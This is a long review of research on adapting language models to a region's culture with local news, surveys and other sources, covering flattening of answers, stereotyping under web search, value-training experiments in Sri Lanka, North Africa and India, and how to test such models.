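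The newest large models know far more. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95 per cent of the full test correctly, though an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped it. GLM-5.3 scored about 85 per cent. The regional comparison covers only the smaller models, so the gap between Paris and the rest may be narrower in a current frontier model. But a model that knows the facts about every region can still treat one of them as the default.

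### How a majority becomes everyone

Unequal coverage leaves a model with the wrong proportions, and if the model always gives the most likely answer, its output doesn't show the proportions at all. Suppose 60 per cent of families in a province serve lamb after a funeral and 40 per cent serve fish. Most reporters live in the provincial capital, where lamb is usual, so 80 per cent of the funeral meals in the newspaper are lamb.

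Training moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text, so "lamb" approaches 80 per cent and "fish" 20 per cent. The model then reproduces the newspaper's voice error of 20 points, but it still contains the information that some families serve fish.

When someone asks a question, the software has to choose a word. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. If *p* is the original probability of an option, the software uses

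$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "lamb" 80 per cent of the time. This rises to 94 per cent at 0.5 and approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. At temperatures near zero, a resident who asks what families in the province serve will read only about lamb, although 40 per cent of families serve fish and fish made up 20 per cent of the dishes in the newspaper.

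A practice can dominate local news even if most people in the region don't follow it. If 45 per cent of families serve lamb but lamb makes up 55 per cent of the meals in the news, a model that always picks the most likely answer will say "lamb" every time. A 10-point imbalance in the news is enough for the model to present a minority's custom as everyone's.

Common ways of scoring models encourage this. A model that always answers "lamb" matches a randomly chosen family 60 per cent of the time, while one that gives both answers in their true proportions matches only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a developer who picks the model with the higher accuracy will pick the one that never mentions fish. "Lamb" is a good answer to what most families serve, but it is a mistake to present it as what all families serve.

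### Flattening after training on survey answers

This loss of variety within a group is called flattening. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured a closely related effect in six small models, with four to nine billion weights. They used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, taking 20 people from each country for training and another 80 for testing. The models received a description of each person, including country, age, sex, social class and education, and had to answer 31 questions as that person would.

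Fine-tuning brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to the real ones on a 100-point scale. It also made the answers much more alike.

| Measure | Real people | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers from different countries, out of 100 | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |
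| Number of different options used per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

Some loss of variety is unavoidable in a test like this. Two teachers of the same age and class may disagree about religion, but a model given identical descriptions of them can't distinguish them. Even if it gives the best possible guess for each person, its answers will vary less than the real ones. This effect is unlikely to explain why some models used barely more than one option for people in countries as different as Nigeria and New Zealand.

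The fine-tuned models did not always give the majority's answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues think the models gave a cautious middle option that was close to most people's answers. But "trust somewhat" would have scored better, because an option that more than half of people choose is always the closest on average. Flattening can therefore produce a uniform answer that most of the group would not choose.

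These models learned from survey answers, not news, so the experiment doesn't show how much a newspaper archive would reduce the variety of a model's answers. It does show that an average score can improve while that variety collapses. If our developer compares the adapted model with the province's 150 survey respondents, the comparison should include how often the model gives the less common answers.

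### Local names on the surface

Flattening also affects what models write. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked three models from 2025 to translate 60 English maths problems for schoolchildren in India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them to the local culture. They tracked what happened to every name, food, currency and other detail across seven languages.

The adapted problems contained less variety than the English ones in all 21 combinations of model and language. Personal names lost the most, an average of 2.64 bits of entropy, which is equivalent to dividing the number of equally common names by about six. The test may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers chose the English problems for their variety and the models adapted each one separately. A teacher working on one problem at a time might also keep using the same few names, but a model can repeat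 them in problems for every school in a country.

Models mostly changed only surface details. They kept "third-graders" in problems for India, although Indian schools call that year Standard 3. In problems for Pakistan, they replaced an Easter egg hunt with an egg-searching competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition.

When two places share a language, details from the larger one can dominate a model's output, as happened with Bengali. The instructions specified pupils in India, but 77 of 101 mentions of money in the Bengali problems used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi problems always used Indian rupees. If our developer's province shares a language with a larger neighbour, a model may replace local details with the neighbour's, and the mistake will look right to anyone outside the province.

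### Social differences within a country

Even an accurate picture of a region's average hides differences between its people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 30 countries in 2023 and 2024. The researchers did not ask the models to imitate anyone, so the results show whose opinions the models' default answers resemble.

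The default answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes. Among religious groups, they were closest to Protestants' answers and furthest from Muslims'. The differences between groups were small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the averages for Sweden and Bulgaria were 0.09 apart.

Some results do not fit the idea that the most visible people dominate. People on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models slightly more than city dwellers did, and people who spent little or no time online agreed more than average. Women agreed more than men, but only by about 0.01. The share of text that a group writes or appears in is therefore a poor guide to how closely a finished model will match that group's opinions. Companies also train models on people's preferences after the initial training, which may change whose views the models reflect.

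Wightman and colleagues then asked how well a person's country predicts their agreement with a model. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. That was about as much as 15 social factors together, including age, education, income and religion. Country and social factors combined explained 28 to 43 per cent, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

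On 21 questions about basic values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or adventure, country mattered much less for most of the models. The researchers suggest that political and social questions may depend more on national debates and media. For our developer, a label such as "a resident of the province" could therefore help a model more with opinions on public issues than with personal values. Two residents with different incomes and religions may also need different answers.

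### Web search and stereotypes

Retrieval lets a model look up a custom instead of guessing, so it might seem to avoid these problems. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small Gemini model connected to Google Search. The test used about 34,000 questions on everyday life in ten countries and about 2,600 short stories in which the model had to judge whether someone's behaviour was socially acceptable.

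Search improved the results on both tests. On questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent. Without search, the model named Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, while with search it correctly chose "coffee", short for the club Ethiopian Coffee.

Search also made the model more likely to stereotype. In another test, the researchers described a person by a single trait, such as being "a fighter", and asked for the person's nationality, with options such as Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. The only correct answer was that it was impossible to tell. With search, the model chose the stereotypical nationality considerably more often.

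One explanation is that web pages repeat stereotypes and the model treated them as fact. Another is that a model with search results in front of it is more likely to answer, even when it should decline. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the effect may differ in newer and larger models.

The researchers also tried retrieval from a database of cultural information, which included 6,871 sentences such as "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional." Gemini still avoided stereotypes better with this database than with web search. Perhaps the sentences did less harm because they identified the claims as stereotypes, whereas a web page might state them as facts, but the study didn't test this explanation.

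Better knowledge did not make the model's writing more convincing. Ninety people, nine from each country, rated how culturally informed its stories seemed, and neither search nor the database made a significant difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. The result is also partly explained by the model with search sometimes summarising information instead of telling a story, which the raters marked down.

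Searching the province's news archive could cause the same trouble as searching the web. If somebody asks what the people of a mountain village are like, the search will return whatever the papers have written about the village, which may be three articles about a feud. The developer should test the model with questions like this and check that it declines to generalise.

### Adding minority and community outlets

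Researchers have documented the problems much more than they have tested remedies, so the case for most remedies rests on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do not propose a remedy, and Almeida Carneiro and colleagues leave regional training text and retrieval for future work.

The most direct way to include missing groups is to add their own outlets, such as a minority-language weekly or a community radio station. These can supply subjects and words that the main daily never prints. An easy first step is to keep minority-language articles, which data cleaning can remove, as happened in the Swedish project.

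The main difficulty is that minority outlets are small. If a minority weekly has 5 million tokens and the rest of the archive has 500 million, the weekly supplies only 1 per cent of the training text. Raising that to 10 per cent would mean training on each of its articles about eleven times, and the model might memorise them. Retrieval suits small outlets better, because one relevant article can be useful even if the outlet has published few others.

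Community outlets also have dominant voices. A weekly for a religious minority may quote its clergy far more often than its teenagers. Adding the weekly to a dataset that had no coverage of the minority would be an improvement, but it would supply the leaders' account of the group rather than a sample of what its members think.

### Reweighting by population

Reweighting by population can, in principle, remove the voice error. Wightman and colleagues used a version of this to analyse their survey data, but nobody appears to have tested it for training a model on local news.

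Their results suggest that developers probably can't make plentiful national news resemble a province by reweighting it to match the province's population. They reweighted each country's respondents so that all the countries had similar mixes of age, education, income and other characteristics. If social make-up had caused the differences between countries, this should have shrunk them, but they hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Applying this result to news assumes that provinces differ in the way countries do.

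Reweighting the province's own news makes more sense, although it has a cost. Suppose women are half of the residents but supply 260 of 1,000 quotations. Each woman's quotation would then count 1.92 times and each man's 0.68 times. Estimates from unequally weighted data are less precise, and statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

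where *w* is the weight of each quotation. Here the 1,000 quotations are worth about 770 equally weighted ones. If women supplied only 130 of them, as Pakistan's figures would imply, the effective number would fall to about 450.

Reweighting quotations to match the population is riskier for small groups. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of residents but supplies 1 per cent of quotations, each of its quotations has to count ten times. If they all come from the chair of one association, that person would speak for a tenth of the province. Before reweighting, the developer should count how many different people each group's quotations come from.

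### Saying who holds a view

Even a model trained on balanced text will hide differences within a region if it gives one answer for everyone. It could instead include the differences in its answer, as in "Lamb is usual in the capital, and many families on the coast serve fish." Readers could then judge whether the answer applies to them.

Newspapers can often support statements about particular places, because articles name them. They seldom contain reliable proportions, so the model should avoid adding "60 per cent" or even "most" unless a survey supports it. Attributing views to a group can also create a new stereotype. "Farmers oppose the reservoir" is no better than "residents oppose the reservoir" if a third of the farmers support it. It is safer to report who expressed an opinion and on what occasion, as in "three farmers objected at the public meeting in March".

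None of the studies of flattening or search tested this kind of answer. The developer could test it by choosing twenty questions that clearly divided the 150 survey respondents and checking whether the model's answers mention both sides. People from each side should then read the answers and say whether they recognise their own reasons. If only the larger group does, the model is still describing the minority as outsiders see it.

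## Values and norms: what happens when models are trained on regional text

A model can learn that three farmers objected to a reservoir from a newspaper article that quotes them. But reporters rarely quote anyone saying that people should attend a colleague's funeral, so a developer who wants a model to learn this norm from the news has to use less direct evidence.

The developer could use the news as a source of values, training the model on the archive as printed and hoping that it works out the norms behind the events. Or the developer could find out from a survey what residents value and use the news only as a source of situations. For example, the archive has a court report about two cousins who left a wedding before the groom's grandmother. A model trained on the report itself would have to infer that leaving early gives offence. But if a survey has already shown that residents value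 respect for elders, another model can rewrite the report as a lesson in respecting them, still set in the province.

The projects that report better scores on values mostly took those values from surveys, so it is hard to tell what the news text contributed.

### Turning Sri Lankan news into lessons about values

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the values of Sri Lankans using examples made from Sri Lankan news. They began with a list of 51 possible values, most of which came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey. Another 15 came from chatbots that they had asked about Sri Lankan society.

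They then asked Sri Lankans about these values in an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. In 30 days they got 205 responses, just over half of the 385 they wanted, and 162 of the respondents were Sinhalese. They kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. Respect for elders ranked highest at 97 per cent, while peace got 32 per cent, democracy 11 per cent and opposition to corruption 8 per cent.

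The researchers attribute the low figures partly to how they asked the questions. They had noticed that many people called political freedom unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it when the question described a situation. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Sri Lankans don't care about peace. The researchers still excluded the 11 rejected values from everything that followed, so the wording of the questionnaire helped determine what the models could learn.

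The researchers then turned to the news. They had 73,068 usable English articles from 2009 to 2023, published by two outlets, the *Daily Mirror* and News First. GPT-5-Mini labelled each article with the one value that fitted it best, or with none, which left 46,717 articles with a value. The same model then rewrote these as about 150,000 short examples, each with a one-sentence situation, the name of a value and an explanation of how the situation supports that value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions.

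Three Sri Lankans checked 100 of the value labels and largely agreed with one another (0.81, where 1 is perfect). That is good evidence that the labels make sense, but it doesn't show that the articles would have led anyone to those 40 values without the list. With a list from a Norwegian survey, GPT-5-Mini could probably have turned many of the same articles into lessons about Norwegian values.

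The examples also leave out much of what a model might learn about norms from a newspaper. Muthugala and colleagues allowed only situations that support a value, and they discarded any output that went against the culture. A report about an official who hired an unqualified nephew could show how people weigh family duty against fairness, but in this format the example has to support one or the other. The researchers acknowledge that their data cover conflicts between values poorly.

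Tamil speakers could take part in the survey, but the training and test data contain no Tamil. The articles include coverage of the war between the government and the Tamil Tigers, and all the training examples about that war were made from two English-language outlets. A developer with a similar archive would have to add Tamil newspapers before claiming to represent the whole country.

### What the Sri Lankan models learned

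Muthugala and colleagues trained three models on 120,000 of the news examples mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. They also wrote 1,000 test items, about half of them adapted from an existing Sinhala knowledge test. Each item has a question and two statements, and the model must say whether the first statement, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that the scoring software could not match to any of the four options.

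| Model | English | Sinhala | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, before training | 72.9 | 49.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights trained | 92.5 | 80.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 73.9 | 84.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 72.6 | 56.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 73.6 | 73.5 | 1.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, before training | 81.3 | 65.5 | 0.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.0 | 40.8 | 0.1 |

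The Qwen models improved a great deal in Sinhala, but part of the improvement has nothing to do with values. The starting versions had little practice in following instructions and often failed to give one of the four permitted answers. If the software counted those failures as wrong, the accuracy of the readable answers is

$$\text{accuracy among readable answers} = \frac{\text{overall accuracy}}{1 - \text{share unreadable}}$$

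For the 9B model, overall accuracy rose from 64.5 to 73.6 per cent. Among readable answers it was 74.8 per cent before training and 74.5 per cent afterwards, so the overall gain came from giving more readable answers rather than choosing better ones. The 4B model with all its weights trained did improve among readable answers, from 74.6 to 86.3 per cent. Counting only readable answers may understate the benefit of training, because the questions that the starting models failed to answer readably could have been the harder ones.

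Aya Expanse got worse, especially in Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues think it needed different training settings. The same model did best of all in English at writing explanations like those in the training data. It had evidently learned to explain why a situation supports a value without getting better at judging which behaviour is justifiable.

It is unknown how much of the Qwen models' gain came from news. The main comparison did not include a model trained on the 50,000 general instructions alone, or one trained on the same 40 values with invented situations. Either model might have performed equally well.

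The best adapted model scored 86.3 per cent overall. Several large general models scored lower, but four scored higher. The best of these, Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable Google model, scored 95.1 per cent in English and 95.5 per cent in Sinhala with no Sri Lankan training from the researchers. Mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt also made much less difference than the choice of language. Both results suggest that the test mostly measures knowledge of Sinhala and a general sense of right and wrong. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 40 values are familiar everywhere and say they are testing how a model applies them in Sri Lankan settings. A developer adapting a model for a province needs a narrower test, because a model could know that respect is good without knowing that colleagues are expected at a funeral.

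### Local news retold by survey respondents

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) separated values from situations more visibly. They adapted a small Qwen model to Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Little written text exists in either dialect, so they used a much larger model to generate some.

They took the values from the World Values Survey, turning the answers of Egyptian and Moroccan participants into 1,200 short descriptions of people, or personas. They took the subject matter from local news articles and Wikipedia pages. One published example uses the persona of Zohra, a 49-year-old married woman in rural Morocco who has no formal education, considers religion very important and believes that most people can be trusted. They gave a model her description, an article about drainage works near Casablanca and some dialect words, and prompted it to write a conversation in Moroccan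 Arabic that reflects her values.

The researchers also trained their model directly on local news, but the Egyptian and Moroccan articles made up only 567 million of the 98.6 billion words in the training mixture, or about 0.6 per cent. The articles were in standard Arabic, so they were of limited use for teaching dialect.

The finished model matched survey respondents better than a comparable Qwen model did on most of 13 groups of questions. The exceptions were religious values in Morocco, political participation in Egypt, and postmaterialism (a preference for goals such as self-expression over economic and physical security) in both.

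But the test questions also came from the World Values Survey. The personas include life satisfaction and trust in others, and the test has groups of questions on well-being and trust. A model trained on thousands of texts by imaginary survey respondents should do better on that survey, even if every article had been about an unrelated topic in another country. Flattening toward the most common answer can also look like better alignment, because a model's score on a question is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as the model.

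El Mekki and colleagues compared the separate Egyptian and Moroccan versions of their model with a merged one. They also tracked reading comprehension and translation during training, and most of the improvement came in the first 10 billion tokens. Neither experiment removes the news from the training data, so neither shows whether the news affected the model's values.

The researchers also concede that their generated texts lack the implicit knowledge, humour and sarcasm that news and Wikipedia seldom spell out. The model's answers include some odd mistakes about customs. When asked about the *sebou*, an Egyptian celebration for a newborn, it described putting the baby in holy water as an important Islamic rite. Training still roughly doubled the model's score on a test of Egyptian and Moroccan culture, but that gain could have come from the web pages on food, festivals and landmarks that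 the researchers had collected to teach it about local culture.

### Indian models with American opinions

Training on regional text can also fail to bring a model's values closer to the region's. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested six models adapted or built for India and six general ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. When the prompt didn't mention India, all six Indian models were farther from India on this map than the United States was.

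Other prompts helped a little. With some of them, the largest Indian model, Sarvam-M, came closer to India than the United States is. However, the model it was built from, by the French company Mistral, was closer still, so the adaptation for India had apparently moved it away from India.

The ten questions are a narrow test, so Agarwal and colleagues added 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country. If *S* is the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1, a model's tilt is

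$$\text{tilt} = \frac{S(\text{model}, \text{India}) - S(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - S(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

Dividing by the distance between the two countries' answers makes the questions comparable, since a model can't lean far towards either country when their answers are nearly the same. A tilt of 1 means that the model answers as Indians do, and −1 means that it answers as Americans do. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22. None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India on ordinary English prompts.

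Some of the answers resemble those of neither country. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30 per cent of Indian respondents said "very good", compared with 4 per cent of Americans. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, although only 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians chose it. The model's answer tilts towards the American one, but it also flattens the variation among respondents. This may also come from training that discourages models from praising dictatorships, and a developer might well want to keep that effect.

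The etiquette results are more direct evidence about norms. One question describes a guest in India who passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The original Mistral model answered that this was unacceptable, while Sarvam-M answered that it was acceptable. On 29 questions about Indian norms that named only the country, accuracy fell from 61 per cent for the Mistral model to 35 per cent for Sarvam-M, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Our developer should run a test like this before and after adaptation, since the adapted model may get questions about the province's norms wrong that the base model answered correctly.

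Agarwal and colleagues also studied how people write with these models. They asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to compose an email asking for leave. Of these, 91 received suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, with examples including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, a custom associated with the American Fourth of July.

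When Sarvam-M was told that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian. But its style hardly changed, and participants still got phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which read like a menu for tourists. A model adapted with a newspaper's travel pages might write about the province similarly.

### How much news the Indian models had read

The Indian models may have trained on very little local news, so these results are weak evidence against using it. Agarwal and colleagues went through the developers' technical reports and found that almost all the models relied on instructions translated from English or on small amounts of local text. They give no figure for news, and one of the few original Hindi sources they mention is a set of about 6,000 articles from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides.

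Machine-translating an instruction about planning a barbecue changes its language but not its subject. A Hindi newspaper at least reports on people in India and addresses readers there, so it meets the place premise far better than a translated instruction does. It is also close to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend, text that local people have written in their own languages. They attribute the failures to the Indian models having learned from too little of this text. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding more.

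The result for Krutrim-2 is weak evidence against that explanation. An Indian company seems to have trained the model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, but it still leaned towards American opinion. Without a breakdown of the training text, nobody outside the company can tell how much Indian news it included.

### Cultural facts and cultural values

The Swedish experiments showed that news teaches models facts about a place. If a model's values followed from its knowledge, training on news would be enough to adapt its values too. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, using Wikipedia instead of news.

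Their main method imitates how people learn norms from those around them. Two copies of a large Llama model played characters in an everyday scene, such as a researcher and a mentor discussing a project in China. A language model then noted what each speaker was trying to do and whether that was expected in the culture. For instance, a speaker might stay modest while praising the work of someone senior. The researchers trained smaller models on the conversations and notes, then had them answer 44 World Values Survey questions as if they were actual respondents from Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan.

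| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Answers matching the respondent's |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Conversations and notes on intentions | 39.7% |
| Conversations only | 34.5% |
| Notes on intentions only | 31.2% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6% |

The mathematics conversations, included to check whether any extra training would help, made little difference. The researchers then made two sets of conversations about cultural facts. For the first, GPT-4 turned Wikipedia's general descriptions of the cultures into 200 conversations. In the second, role-playing characters told each other about things like kung pao chicken or the Heinerfest, a German festival. Neither set improved the model's match with the survey.

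This result suggests that a model can learn facts about a culture without picking up its values. It can learn what goes into kung pao chicken, for example, without learning who should pay for the meal. But the experiment used one model and a small amount of text. Encyclopedia articles also probably contain fewer clues to norms than newspapers, whose court reports, for instance, show people taking offence.

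Liu and colleagues also guided the characters in the successful conversations with descriptions drawn from two well-known schemes for comparing national cultures. One is the World Values Survey's map of survival and self-expression, the same map on which the United States was closer to India than the Indian models were. Survey research therefore again supplied some of the values, and the results were scored against the same survey. The gains also varied between models, and Qwen2.5 7B, which had started with the best match, became slightly worse in English.

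### How little culture there is in later training

Even if a model learned the province's norms from its newspapers, the developer would usually then train it on instructions so that it could hold a conversation, and most instructions have nothing to do with any province. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of cultural content in each stage of training by having a language model label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets.

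| Dataset | Use in training | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning which answers people prefer | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Following instructions | 68% |

The last row shows that instructions can contain more cultural content. Volunteers who spoke many languages wrote the Aya Dataset, whereas newer collections contain a lot of mathematics and science. Subject matter doesn't explain the whole difference, because even in the humanities and arts the share falls from 88 per cent in CulturaX to 49 per cent in Dolci Instruct.

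The method somewhat exaggerates the fall. The labelling model read whole web pages for CulturaX but only the users' requests for the later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention a holiday. The CulturaX sample also contains 10,000 documents for most languages and only 100,000 for English, so it gives small languages much more weight than they have on the web.

"Cultural content" is also a loose category. It includes any sample that mentions a local food or festival, and most of the labelled content was general or factual in this way. Much less of it concerned preferences or social norms. Human annotators often disagreed about the labels, and their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language. The 65 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the text could teach a model values. Still, the drop from 65 to less than 1 per cent is too large for these problems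 to explain.

Sahu and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the culture a model learns in pretraining is lost in later training. If the loss is large, our developer could spend a year cleaning an archive and then lose much of its effect in an afternoon of general instruction training.

They tried two remedies on a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya. The obvious one was to further train the version that could already follow instructions on only the cultural samples, about 475,000 of 3.1 million. Its accuracy on the etiquette test that Sarvam-M had failed rose only from 70.8 to 71.0 per cent, while its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

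The other remedy was to keep all 3.1 million samples and label them with details such as the type of cultural content, the place and the subject. For the version of Tiny Aya without instruction training, etiquette accuracy was 73.4 per cent after training with labels and 65.4 per cent after the same training without them. Labels also raised accuracy on a test of social bias by 6 points, but the score for knowledge of everyday life in different countries fell by one point.

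The two remedies began from different versions of the model, so it isn't fair to compare their gains directly. The labels also described the language and the task, and it's unclear from the experiment which part of them helped. Still, a developer would probably do better to keep a broad mixture of instructions and label the ones about the province than to train on those alone. Neither remedy used news, but Mukherjee and colleagues' place labels on news articles apply a similar idea earlier in training.

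### Whether news alone has changed a model's values

Nobody has yet shown that training a model on ordinary local news gives it the values of the people the news serves. The training examples in the Sri Lankan and North African projects included survey results. The Indian models were trained on an unknown amount of news, and the experiment on cultural facts used none.

An earlier experiment by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used news and the Bible to look for changes in a model's values. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, training on this content could not reliably move a model towards a chosen culture. But the collections were apparently translations of the same text into many languages, so their content did not vary by region. The result is therefore weak evidence about newspapers that cover different places.

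The strongest evidence that news can change a model's judgements comes from Waight and colleagues' training experiment with scripted Chinese articles, which involved no survey or rewriting. But the government wrote those articles to promote a view of itself, whereas local newspapers don't campaign for norms such as attending funerals. The experiment measured whether the model's answers favoured the government, not whether they matched what Chinese people value.

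A developer could separate the two uses of news by training four copies of a model, two on the province's news and two on the same amount of news from another province in the same language. In each pair, one copy would train on the articles as printed and the other on articles rewritten to support values from the first province's survey. Suppose the original model agrees with residents on 50 per cent of questions about norms, and the four copies score as follows.

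| | The province's news | Another province's news |
|---|---|---|
| Articles rewritten to support surveyed values | 70% | 68% |
| Articles as printed | 52% | 50% |

In this invented example, the survey accounts for 18 points of the gain and the choice of newspaper for 2. A study that reported scores for only the first copy and the original model would show a gain of 20 points, and readers might easily credit all of it to the newspaper. If the copy trained on the province's articles as printed had scored 60 per cent instead of 52, the news alone would have passed on some values.

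The test would need to ask about norms that differ between the two provinces, such as whether guests may leave a wedding before the oldest person does. On a test like the Sri Lankan one, where a general model already scores 95 per cent, models trained on news from either province would probably score about equally well.

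## Other sources of cultural data, and how to check any of them

Local news can teach a model facts and wording, but nobody has shown that it teaches values. That is a reason to give up on newspapers only if another source does better. The alternatives include surveys, encyclopedia articles, social media posts and text that residents write on request, each with its own authors and gaps.

| Source | Who speaks | What it leaves out | Cost | Targets it suits |
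|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | Reporters and the people they quote | Ordinary events and familiar customs | Often one licence for a whole archive | Language use, local facts |
| Surveys | A sample of residents | Reasons, settings and anything not on the questionnaire | High for each person interviewed | Opinions, values |
| Encyclopedia articles | Volunteer editors, who may live elsewhere | Small places and everyday habits | Almost nothing | Facts, mostly about whole countries |
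| Social media posts | People who like posting | People who only read, or are offline | Little to collect, a lot to clean | Informal language, some opinions and norms |
| Text written on request | Residents whom the developer recruits | Whatever the instructions fail to bring up | Many hours of paid work | Norms, everyday language |

Convenience seems to influence which sources researchers choose. Chakraborty and colleagues examined 320 papers that introduced cultural datasets and found that relatively few drew on values surveys or social science theories. They suggest that the field may be giving up precision about culture to gain scale.

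### Survey answers, Wikipedia and descriptions of norms

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three sources: World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles about a culture's history and customs, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms. They used LoRA to train a separate copy of a model for each of ten cultures, such as Korean or Arabic (represented by Iraq and Jordan), then had every copy judge whether texts from each of the ten cultures were offensive.

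If training gives a model something specific to Korea, the Korean copy should be the best of the ten at judging Korean texts. The researchers turned this idea into a distinctiveness score. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of the copy trained for culture *i* on texts from culture *j*. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_k M_{k,i}}$$

and *D* is 1 if every copy does best on its own culture.

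| Training text | *D*: Llama | *D*: Gemma | *D*: Qwen | F1: Llama | F1: Gemma | F1: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| Norms | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
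| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Training Llama on survey answers alone did not improve its score of 30.0. It did cut the share of unusable answers from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent, so the model had learned to follow the instructions without judging any better. Norms gave better results than survey answers alone, probably because norms describe what somebody did and in what setting.

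Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding narratives to survey data consistently makes the copies more distinctive. Their figures support this for norms but not for Wikipedia. Adding Wikipedia to the survey alone lowered *D* for Gemma and Qwen, and adding it to the survey plus norms lowered *D* for all three models.

The score also has a flaw. If all ten copies were identical, each would tie for best on every culture and *D* would be a perfect 1. Qwen's high scores may therefore mean that its copies hardly differ. Subtracting the average score of the other nine copies from the score of a culture's own copy would be safer, because the result would be zero if the copies were identical.

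Training on one source could also damage a model's general abilities. Llama's score on a test of subjects such as biology and mathematics fell from 45.4 to 19.6 after training on norms alone, but rose to 50.4 after training on both norms and survey answers. The researchers think the score fell mostly because the model became worse at following instructions.

None of this training text was news, and judging offensiveness is only one kind of behaviour. For our developer, the result suggests that a few hundred descriptions of the province's norms could add something the 150 survey responses lack.

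### What people post about culture shock

Social media posts could supply such descriptions cheaply. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 720,000 English TikTok comments posted between 2019 and 2023 under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". Language models selected the comments about culture, extracted who does what in which setting, and grouped similar claims. Dropping groups of fewer than five claims left 11,754 short descriptions, such as one about people in Japan not tipping. The same method produced another 11,236 from Reddit.

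These comments partly make up for what local news leaves out. A provincial reporter has no reason to explain that wedding guests wait for the oldest person to go before they leave, but a visitor who got it wrong may well post about it. But visitors mostly see what happens in public, such as tipping and driving, and few people may visit a small province. Collecting only English comments also excludes residents who post in their own language.

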